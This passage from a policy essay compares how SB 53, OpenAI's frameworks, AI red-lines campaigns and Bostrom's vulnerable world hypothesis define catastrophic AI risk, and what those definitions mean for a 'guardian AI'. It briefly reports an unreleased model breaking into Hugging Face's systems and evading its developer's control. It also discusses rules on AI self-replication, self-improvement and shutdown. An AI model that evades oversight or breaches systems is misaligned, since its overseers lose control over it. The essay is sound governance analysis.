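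The most important exclusion from the definition is "lawful activity of the federal government". It covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies, however many people an operation kills, so the definition does not include nuclear deterrence. Under a separate clause, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal operations. The state had a good reason to be careful, since the US Constitution gives states very little power to regulate those operations. But legislators could have included them in the definition and exempted federal agencies from the law's duties instead. Anyone who copied the definition into a guardian AI's specification would copy the exclusion too, even in a country where California's constitutional reason does not apply.

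The definition's numerical thresholds will probably last. The state's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". The law also doesn't adjust the $1 billion property threshold for inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now, so the property threshold will slowly fall in real terms while the casualty threshold stays the same.

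### From 100 people to 50

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and would have required them to be able to shut their models down. Critical harm included "mass casualties", which the bill did not quantify, and at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes the model committed with limited human oversight. It also included other grave harms of comparable severity.

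That last category would have let the law cover disasters that nobody had thought of, but a court would have had to decide which harms were comparable. SB 53's closed list of three routes leaves judges less to decide but excludes anything its drafters did not foresee.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wanted to prevent the same outcomes as Wiener and agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

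Wiener's second bill first had a higher casualty threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and included models that only assisted in a cyberattack.

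By September the figure was 50. The committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists how legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the exemptions for public information, share prices and federal activity. The opponents included two technology industry groups, and Anthropic supported the bill.

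The list omits the change from 100 people to 50, and the committee gave no reason for it. Unlike the listed changes, this one widened the definition. It may have been offered to the bill's supporters in return for their concessions, but that is a guess. Legislators halved the casualty threshold between July and September, but this need not mean they had changed how much they valued life.

New York has since adopted the same figures. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the act's threshold as more than 50 people or $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the law as a shared benchmark with California, so the match is not independent evidence that 50 is the right number. From January 2027, companies in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within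 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it goes further on enforcement. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from their own bill.

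### Five invented events

The table applies two versions of SB 53 to five invented events. In each event, a frontier model materially contributed to the harm, and the only casualties are the deaths listed.

| Event | July 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack destroys $1.1 billion of property and kills nobody | Covered | Covered if the model acted without meaningful human oversight |
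| A nerve gas attack kills 45 people | Too small | Too small |
| Ten unrelated incidents kill ten people each | No single incident is large enough | No single incident is large enough |
| A federal agency lawfully uses an unsupervised AI to cut a foreign city's power, and 500 people die | Covered | Excluded |
| Hospitals rely on a model that gets some drug doses slightly wrong, and 3,000 patients die early over ten years | No single incident | No single incident |

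The cyberattack shows how much an attribution rule can matter. If criminals directed the model at every step, the attack had meaningful human oversight, so it doesn't fit the second route. It would count only if the model had also evaded someone's control. A guardian that used this definition would stop an AI that attacked a bank by itself but ignore a gang that used the same AI to do the same damage. A defender of the law can reply that the police already pursue human hackers, and that a model able to help an attacker can also help the engineers who protect a network.

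The gas attack falls six casualties short of the threshold. But the law defines a risk rather than an event, so the actual toll does not fully settle whether the attack qualifies. If the gas could foreseeably have killed 500 people, the company should have planned for such an attack, even though only 45 died. A guardian would also have to apply its size threshold to a forecast, because it has to act before anyone can count the dead.

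The ten unrelated incidents kill 100 people in total, almost twice as many as a single incident that kills 51 and counts as a catastrophe. One reason to treat them differently is that a large disaster can overwhelm a city's hospitals, and another is that engineers can learn from a small accident before the next one. These reasons are weaker if the same fault in the same model contributed to all ten. The July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" might have allowed related incidents to be counted together, but the enacted law requires a single incident.

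The power cut is the only event in the table that the July draft clearly covered and the enacted law clearly leaves out. The exclusion applies only to the US federal government, so the 500 deaths would count if a British agency carried out the same operation with a Californian company's model. The operation must also be "lawful", and governments often dispute whether an attack on a power grid is lawful. A guardian would have to decide whether the operation was lawful before the power was cut, or accept the agency's own opinion.

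The dosing errors kill the most people but fall well outside the definition, because they don't occur in a single incident and a dosing mistake is not one of the three routes. Other laws, such as those on medical devices and negligence, may deal with them. A state can sensibly rely on its thousands of other laws, but a guardian that enforced only this definition would let the errors continue.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

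OpenAI uses a much higher threshold in its own safety rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if its harm is also "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. The dosing errors would probably fail this test too, since hospitals could correct the doses once they noticed. A slow harm that nobody could reverse would pass, but California's single-incident rule would exclude it.

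OpenAI has a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. This follows SB 53 closely but mentions only fatalities, while the law also counts serious injuries. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the company works with two definitions at once. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, its thresholds are 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money.

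Dividing each money threshold by the matching number of people gives a rough idea of how the two kinds of harm compare.

| Rule | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted, and New York's current law | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, taking the lowest figures above | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |

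These ratios are this report's own calculation. No legislature adopted them as a value of life, and they mix deaths with serious injuries. The US Department of Transportation does value preventing a death, recently at about $13 million, to help it decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The text of SB 53 contains no such valuation.

The ratios still give some indication of priorities, because legislators doubled the weight of a person relative to property when they lowered the casualty threshold and left the money threshold unchanged. They could have kept the old balance by lowering the money threshold to $500 million, the figure in SB 1047. The final text doesn't show whether they meant to change the balance or only to adjust one number.

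### Choosing what to measure

Researchers who study risk have long argued that such choices are political. In *Defining Risk* (1984), Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope compared energy technologies and found that no single definition of risk suited every problem. A technology can look better or worse depending on how much weight is given to workers' deaths, public deaths, illness and people's fears. The researchers concluded that "the choice of definition is a political one", because it expresses somebody's view of which harms matter most.

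The psychologist Paul Slovic made the point more bluntly in *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (1999), writing that defining risk is "an exercise in power". One of his examples is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970. Accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal while deaths per employee rose slightly, so whether the mines became safer depends on the measure. The two measures moved in opposite directions because machines allowed fewer miners to dig more coal. A mine owner and a miners' union would have had reason to prefer different measures.

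SB 53's property threshold has a similar effect. To cause more than $1 billion in damage, an AI-directed attack on a gas network would have to burn down more than 1,000 houses worth $1 million each, or more than 20,000 houses worth $50,000 each. Because the rule measures loss in dollars, fewer homes have to be destroyed to pass the threshold in a wealthy neighbourhood, even if no legislator thought rich people's homes matter more.

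The casualty threshold treats people more equally, but it also reflects a choice to count a 90-year-old and a five-year-old the same. A measure based on years of life lost would give the child more weight. Most people would probably prefer the equal count, but health economists often use years of life lost when they compare treatments.

### Whether a published number binds its authors

A defender of SB 53 can accept all this and still think the law is good, because publishing a number limits what the people who set it can do later, even if the number is disputable. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is somewhat arbitrary, since 48 or 53 would work about as well, but once officials have published it, they can't fine someone for driving at 45 because they dislike the driver. Similarly, a company that has published a threshold of 50 deaths cannot easily claim after an accident that 60 deaths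 were not serious.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. They argue that an explicit limit on acceptable risk helps outsiders see when a company weakens its standards, but they found that companies seldom provide one. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

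SB 53 gives companies' frameworks some legal force. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also be penalized for breaking its own rules, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. Companies also write their own frameworks, and can make them harder to violate by keeping them vague.

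OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers evidence for both sides. Its 2025 framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The company promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it concluded that its new model, Astra, might have reached that level and paused some of the work. OpenAI says it then spent several weeks strengthening its protections and decided that they reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The published threshold seems to have delayed a valuable product.

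But OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough while it was rewriting the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs for its most capable training runs.

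The rewrite may well improve the rules, since most of them dated from 2023. But it shows that a company is bound by its published number only until it publishes another. One advantage of putting the number in a law is that a legislature would be slower to change it.

A size threshold also leaves out cases like the breach. The model evaded its developer's control, which is the third route to catastrophe in SB 53, but nobody has reported deaths or damage near the law's thresholds. Many people would want a guardian to stop a model at that point, before it did something worse.

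### A common threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want AI companies to share a minimum standard. At present a company can choose a weak threshold and put pressure on its competitors to do the same. They propose to compare dangers by expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

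In this calculation, the harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $20 million. If AI lets them make 3,000 attempts and succeed 4% of the time, the expected harm rises to $120 million, so AI adds $100 million. A final factor adjusts for how the company releases the model. If admitting only vetted customers cuts exposure to a tenth of what public access would bring, the added harm falls to $10 million.

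Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cybercrime involving a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Their central estimate is that public access would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They describe many of their inputs as their own illustrative estimates. They also count only the harm from attackers, not the help the same AI gives defenders.

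This method would count the ten unrelated incidents in the table because it adds up harm over a year. It would also extend the rule to common crime. Almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. A thousand thefts of $1 million each come to $1 billion, but few people would call them a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues use SB 53's $1 billion figure as a rough reference point, and acknowledge that the law applies it to a single incident while they apply it to a yearly total.

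They found too little evidence to set a figure for biological weapons. The gap is awkward because these weapons are among the clearest examples of what nearly everyone wants to forbid.

Their lowest threshold for cyberattacks is based on what a model can do, not on a dollar amount. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, even occasionally. They argue that the line between never and sometimes is harder to dispute than a line at, say, 5%. This seems right, but the result still depends on how much computing the testers allow. Models do better with more computing, so the proposal sets a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

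A shared threshold would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and the company applied extra safeguards under its framework. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company still restricted the model to selected organisations, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). No published rule required this, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's judgement.

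### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer can publish prohibitions, but a government may refuse to accept them. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Court rulings have been mixed so far. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*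 (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Each side has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, so it is reasonable to want elected officials to decide how the country defends itself. But the people who build a model may know best where it is unreliable, and a government that accepts no limits on surveillance is asking citizens for a great deal of trust. SB 53 does not help settle the dispute, because mass surveillance need not kill anyone or destroy property, and the law excludes lawful federal activity.

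The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A guardian AI would need a similar ability, because it must be able to stop the people who use it. A government that objects to a supplier having that power over its armed forces is unlikely to give it to a guardian whose rules somebody else wrote.

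## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched on 22 September 2025, during the opening weeks of the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers gathered support before anyone had drafted the prohibitions, whereas California's legislators had to define catastrophe because they were writing a law.

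Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed by the launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, a former president of Ireland, the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. No national government is on the list.

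### What the signatories agreed to

The signatories call for "clear and verifiable red lines" to prevent "universally unacceptable risks", and they want robust enforcement. The call names dangers, including engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations, but it doesn't state any rules that could serve as red lines. People who would all regret mass unemployment still disagree about whether a government should ever forbid a machine because it replaces workers.

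In their FAQ, the organisers define red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", and describe them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They say the campaign does not focus on endorsing particular lines, which "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" should define later, but they offer ten examples. Six restrict how people use AI, and four restrict how AI systems behave.

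A rule about use binds whoever operates the system, such as a police force that buys surveillance software, while a rule about behaviour binds the developer, who has to build a system that refuses prohibited requests. Rules about behaviour can be much stricter. The OECD article gives the example of an AI agent that must never track neighbours' movements or monitor public streets for security, even if its user has a legitimate reason to ask. Many shopkeepers would object to this rule because they couldn't use the agent to watch the street outside their shops.

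### From nuclear launches to street cameras

The table orders five of the examples roughly from least to most disputed.

| Example | Who has endorsed a limit | Who permits or does something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | The United States and China, in 2024 | Analysts believe Russia keeps Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for passing on launch orders if a strike kills the leadership |
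| AI help with weapons of mass destruction | Parties to the biological and chemical weapons treaties | Nine states keep nuclear weapons, and Los Alamos, which designs American ones, uses OpenAI's models |
| AI that copies or improves itself without permission | Senior Chinese and Western scientists, in Beijing in 2024 | AI companies use AI to develop better AI, with their own permission |
| AI that poses as a human | The European Union, which requires chatbots to disclose what they are | The same EU law exempts systems authorised to detect crime |
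| Mass surveillance | All 193 members of UNESCO, in 2021 | China, Russia and Britain scan faces in public places, and the EU allows police to do so in some cases |

Even the nuclear example has two versions. The organisers would forbid anyone to delegate launch authority or critical command decisions to AI. In November 2026, António Guterres went further at the Security Council. He said that only humans must decide on nuclear use, and also called the integration of AI into nuclear command and communication systems a recipe for catastrophe, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If an AI system reported incoming missiles and a president had eight minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but would be relying on the AI's report. The organisers' rule would allow this, but Guterres's broader version would not.

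The rule on weapons of mass destruction has three versions, all meant to stop terrorists from building such weapons, but they would restrict quite different people. The campaign's website would forbid deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development" of these weapons, which on a literal reading might cover work at Los Alamos. The OECD article would have AI refuse "detailed, actionable assistance" to unauthorised users, so a government laboratory could presumably get authorisation. The third version, from an expert meeting in London, would stop AI from generating any molecular structure or protein sequence that could be used to make such a weapon, including some sequences that vaccine researchers need.

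According to the OECD article, self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking" because copying is an identifiable act. But the organisers' example also covers AI systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company can authorise its own system to do almost anything, so this rule would prevent accidents and rogue behaviour but not a deliberate race to build self-improving AI.

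Impersonation is a smaller harm than the others, and it is difficult to see why it belongs with engineered pandemics in a list of the worst things AI could do. It also has more defenders. A police officer might use AI to pose as a child to catch people who prey on children, and many voters who dislike deceptive chatbots would approve.

The red line against mass surveillance has the most signatures, but governments agree least about what it forbids. UNESCO's recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance was adopted unanimously, but it isn't binding, and the United States was not a member at the time. China was a member, and its police in Xinjiang have combined cameras, checkpoints and phone data to pick out people for investigation. Moscow's police have used face recognition to find protesters. London's police use it to scan crowds for wanted people, though under far more legal supervision.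 All three governments can say that they oppose mass surveillance and that what they do is ordinary policing.

A red line can also be a rule that the organisers would oppose. According to the OECD article, Chinese providers of generative AI must show that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. That rule is clear, testable and enforced, whereas most of the ten examples lack at least one of these qualities.

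### How sure a developer must be

The OECD article describes a sensible way to define a red line. Drafters identify some behaviour as definitely acceptable and some as definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. For power-seeking, the article suggests banning actions that give an AI system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This wording still leaves a large grey area, since it arguably covers a coding assistant that installs a useful program.

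Once the definition is precise, developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the line. According to the article, they probably could not do this for today's large language models, because nobody understands well enough how the models work and users keep finding ways around the safeguards.

Suppose a model answers a billion requests a year and gives forbidden help with a weapon once in every hundred million, or ten times a year. Read literally, "under any circumstances" would bar anyone from releasing the model. Anyone who tolerates ten violations a year has chosen a probability trigger. The article compares AI with nuclear power, where operators must show an extremely low chance of failure, but does not propose a figure for AI.

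*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces red lines to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage. The paper also finds no consensus on the best way to estimate the large-scale risks of AI, so the science offers little help in choosing red lines. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system operates in too many situations for them to make such a list.

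### The Athens Roundtable

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately in London to name AI risks that nobody should ever permit. The session was part of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law that The Future Society organises. Officials from international bodies and national AI safety institutes took part, along with staff from leading AI companies.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their answers into seven areas:

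- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control over AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- AI control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice, including political surveillance and AI that decides criminal sentences

The participants went further than the call by discussing actual prohibitions, such as an outright ban on AI systems that update themselves while running. The Future Society cautions that these "do not represent full consensus" but are ideas that attracted notable support.

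Several of the proposals contain an undefined threshold. One would bar the release of a highly persuasive AI system if it could shift beliefs on a scale that threatened the autonomy of "a large proportion of users", but it doesn't specify the proportion. The participants themselves expected disputes over what counts as "material" manipulation, and they thought that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary because AI companies already use AI to improve AI. Some wanted strict bans to protect children, while others warned that broad bans could violate children's right to free expression. They also expected governments to claim exemptions for national security.

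One proposal would be a particular problem for guardian AI because it would let AI recommend actions on power grids, water systems and large financial services but never carry them out without a human. A guardian that blocked an attack on a power grid within milliseconds would break this rule. Its designers would need an exception for AI systems that only stop actions or shut down equipment, but that can also be dangerous, as when a guardian shuts down a substation that supplies a hospital.

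The campaign reports that six areas came up independently at every one of its workshops, which it sees as a potential convergence on what is unacceptable. The agreement is real evidence, but the organisers convened the workshops, which presumably drew people who already liked the idea of red lines. The six areas also leave out two from London, critical infrastructure and human rights. Surveillance may be missing only because it didn't come up everywhere. But a treaty limited to the areas everyone raises would omit surveillance, one of the abuses governments are most likely to commit, much as the Genocide Convention omitted political groups.

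Less than three months after the call for an international agreement, the participants in London broadly agreed not to wait for one. They preferred to work through existing laws, procurement rules and coalitions. Some doubted UN processes because many non-democratic states take part and might weaken the standards. The worry is reasonable, but it would be hard to call a rule universal if those states had not helped write it.

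### What governments did in 2026

Governments discussed AI risk often in 2026 but agreed on very few limits. Two days after the call's launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested that rapid progress might become politically possible only after a crisis.

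On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the broadest statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. The countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The leaders want mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and talks about an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not define those thresholds or forbid anything.

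After a White House meeting that month, technology firms adopted a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, Euronews reports in *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed ten principles for responsible development, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

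Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), of 9 November, lists nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", even during training. This resembles one of the campaign's ten examples, which would forbid anyone to develop AI that people cannot immediately terminate. But promising a shutdown mechanism is weaker than banning systems without a reliable one, and the promise doesn't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

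CeSIA, which had campaigned for red lines for a year, said the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that Google, Meta and China did not sign it. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign either.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would give them until November 2027, almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, The Express Tribune reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he again urged governments to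 open negotiations on a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which he had once hoped they would conclude by 2026.

The campaign's modest fallback goal was that by the end of 2026, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations on red lines or a group of willing states would launch them. Neither had happened by early December, and a G20 summit in Miami was still to come on 14 and 15 December.

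### The organisers name a line

The organisers changed their approach in September 2026. CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group, AI Safety Connect, published a statement with one specific demand: that governments limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) argues that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap. Companies currently set and judge their own limits, so the groups want a common threshold that outsiders can verify.

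This red line goes further than the example on the campaign's website, because it would restrict self-improvement even when a company had authorised it. It is less strict in another way, because it lasts only until somebody decides that self-improvement has become safe, while a red line was supposed to hold under any circumstances. The groups do not specify the threshold or the test of safety, so governments would have to negotiate both.

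Four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had backed the statement, compared with more than 50 organisations and 200 individuals at the launch of the original call. This is only rough evidence that support shrinks once campaigners name a specific red line, because the organisers had gathered famous names before the first launch and may not have tried as hard the second time.

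### What the public would ban

Surveys show widespread unease about AI, but few cross-country surveys ask about particular prohibitions. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed about 28,000 adults in 25 countries on how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% more excited than concerned, and 42% equally concerned and excited. People with any of these views could support or oppose every ban on the campaign's list.

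In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70% thought that AI needed regulation. But "regulation" could mean anything from labels on chatbots to prison sentences for their makers, so the result doesn't show which rules people would support.

An older poll asked about autonomous weapons, one of the ten examples. Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries around the end of 2020 for campaigners against these weapons, and found that 61% opposed using them in war and 21% supported it. This is a clear majority, but it falls short of what "universally unacceptable" suggests and is smaller than the share of Americans and Chinese who call human extinction bad.

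A more recent American poll shows how much results can depend on the options offered. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults about AI that surpasses humans. It reported that 64% thought such AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. The two groups would vote the same way on a treaty today, but would disagree once a laboratory announced that it had the proof.

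The OECD article also cites support for red lines among thousands of citizens and experts consulted before an AI summit in Paris, and in a poll of civil society groups. People who answer consultations tend to already care about the subject, so these results are weaker evidence of public opinion.

Pew's survey also found that, in the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. It would make no sense to care so much about who writes a catastrophe-only rule if the writers had little left to decide.

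### A first step or a postponed argument

Diplomats often agree on a general aim before they settle the details, and this sometimes works very well. In 1985 governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that required no cuts in any chemical. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The campaign cites the protocol as a precedent. If the organisers had insisted on ten exact prohibitions in 2025, they would probably have lost many signatories over impersonation or persuasion and gained nothing on nuclear launches. A campaign group also has no authority to write rules for everyone. The call did present the idea to diplomats from more than twenty countries.

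Climate diplomacy is a less encouraging precedent. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous. They didn't adopt a temperature limit until 2010, and they still argue over who should cut emissions. The ozone negotiators had the advantage that a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals and could develop substitutes. Only a few companies build frontier AI too, but none has a substitute to sell that would make a limit on self-improvement painless.

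On the less charitable view, the call attracted so many people because signing it required them to give up so little. OpenAI's chief scientist and a group that wants to pause AI development can both sign a demand for red lines while imagining different ones. This is agreement on an abstract principle, as with Sunstein's example of murder. The events of 2026 fit this view fairly well, since the governments that endorsed human control of AI have not agreed on any new prohibition. But they also fit the other view, because fifteen months is a short time in diplomacy and the refusal of the United States would have stalled even a perfectly drafted treaty.

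On either view, the signatures are good evidence that many informed people want some international prohibitions on AI, but hardly any evidence for a particular prohibition. A government that programmed a guardian to block self-improving AI could not claim the support of all 300 signatories.

Whoever drafts the lines later will therefore have most of the discretion, and they may not be diplomats. Participants in London discussed a system in which governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license private certifiers, who would write the technical criteria and check AI models against them. A government might declare that no AI may give "meaningful" help to a bomb-maker, and a certifier would then decide that a model passes if it answers fewer than five of 100 test questions, a threshold that few of the people who signed the call would ever hear about.

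## Preventing rare catastrophes: the vulnerable world hypothesis

Even a very short list of forbidden outcomes can take enormous power to enforce. Suppose the only rule is that nobody may destroy a city. A guardian AI could mostly enforce this rule today by watching nuclear facilities, because a bomb that powerful needs materials that are very hard to make. If somebody discovered how to build one from household goods, the same rule would require the guardian to watch every household.

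Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines worlds in which technology reaches a level that makes the devastation of civilization almost certain by default. It concludes that making such worlds safe would take far stronger policing and global governance than exist today. Some proposals for a guardian AI start from that conclusion.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent technologies.

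Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. In the optimistic version, governments might have closed physics departments, confiscated glass, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order would have broken down and factions would have fought civil wars with nuclear weapons.

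The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
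- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. That percentage is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 flu pandemic combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

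Bostrom could have set the size threshold at existential catastrophe, and he mentions a version of the hypothesis that does. He chose a lower threshold by asking how bad a disaster must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures. That is a sensible question, but the answer depends on how strongly someone objects to the measures. A person who dislikes surveillance more than Bostrom expects would set the threshold higher, even if they cared just as much about the deaths.

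The paper describes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable.

| Vulnerability | Example | Who causes the devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want to destroy | Watching individuals closely enough to stop them |
| Striking first pays | Weapons that can wipe out an enemy's whole arsenal | A few powerful states that fear one another | A global authority that can disarm and inspect states |
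| Small harms add up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Millions of ordinary people, none of whom does much damage | Rules that every country has to enforce |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Careful people who misjudge a risk | More caution and better risk assessment |

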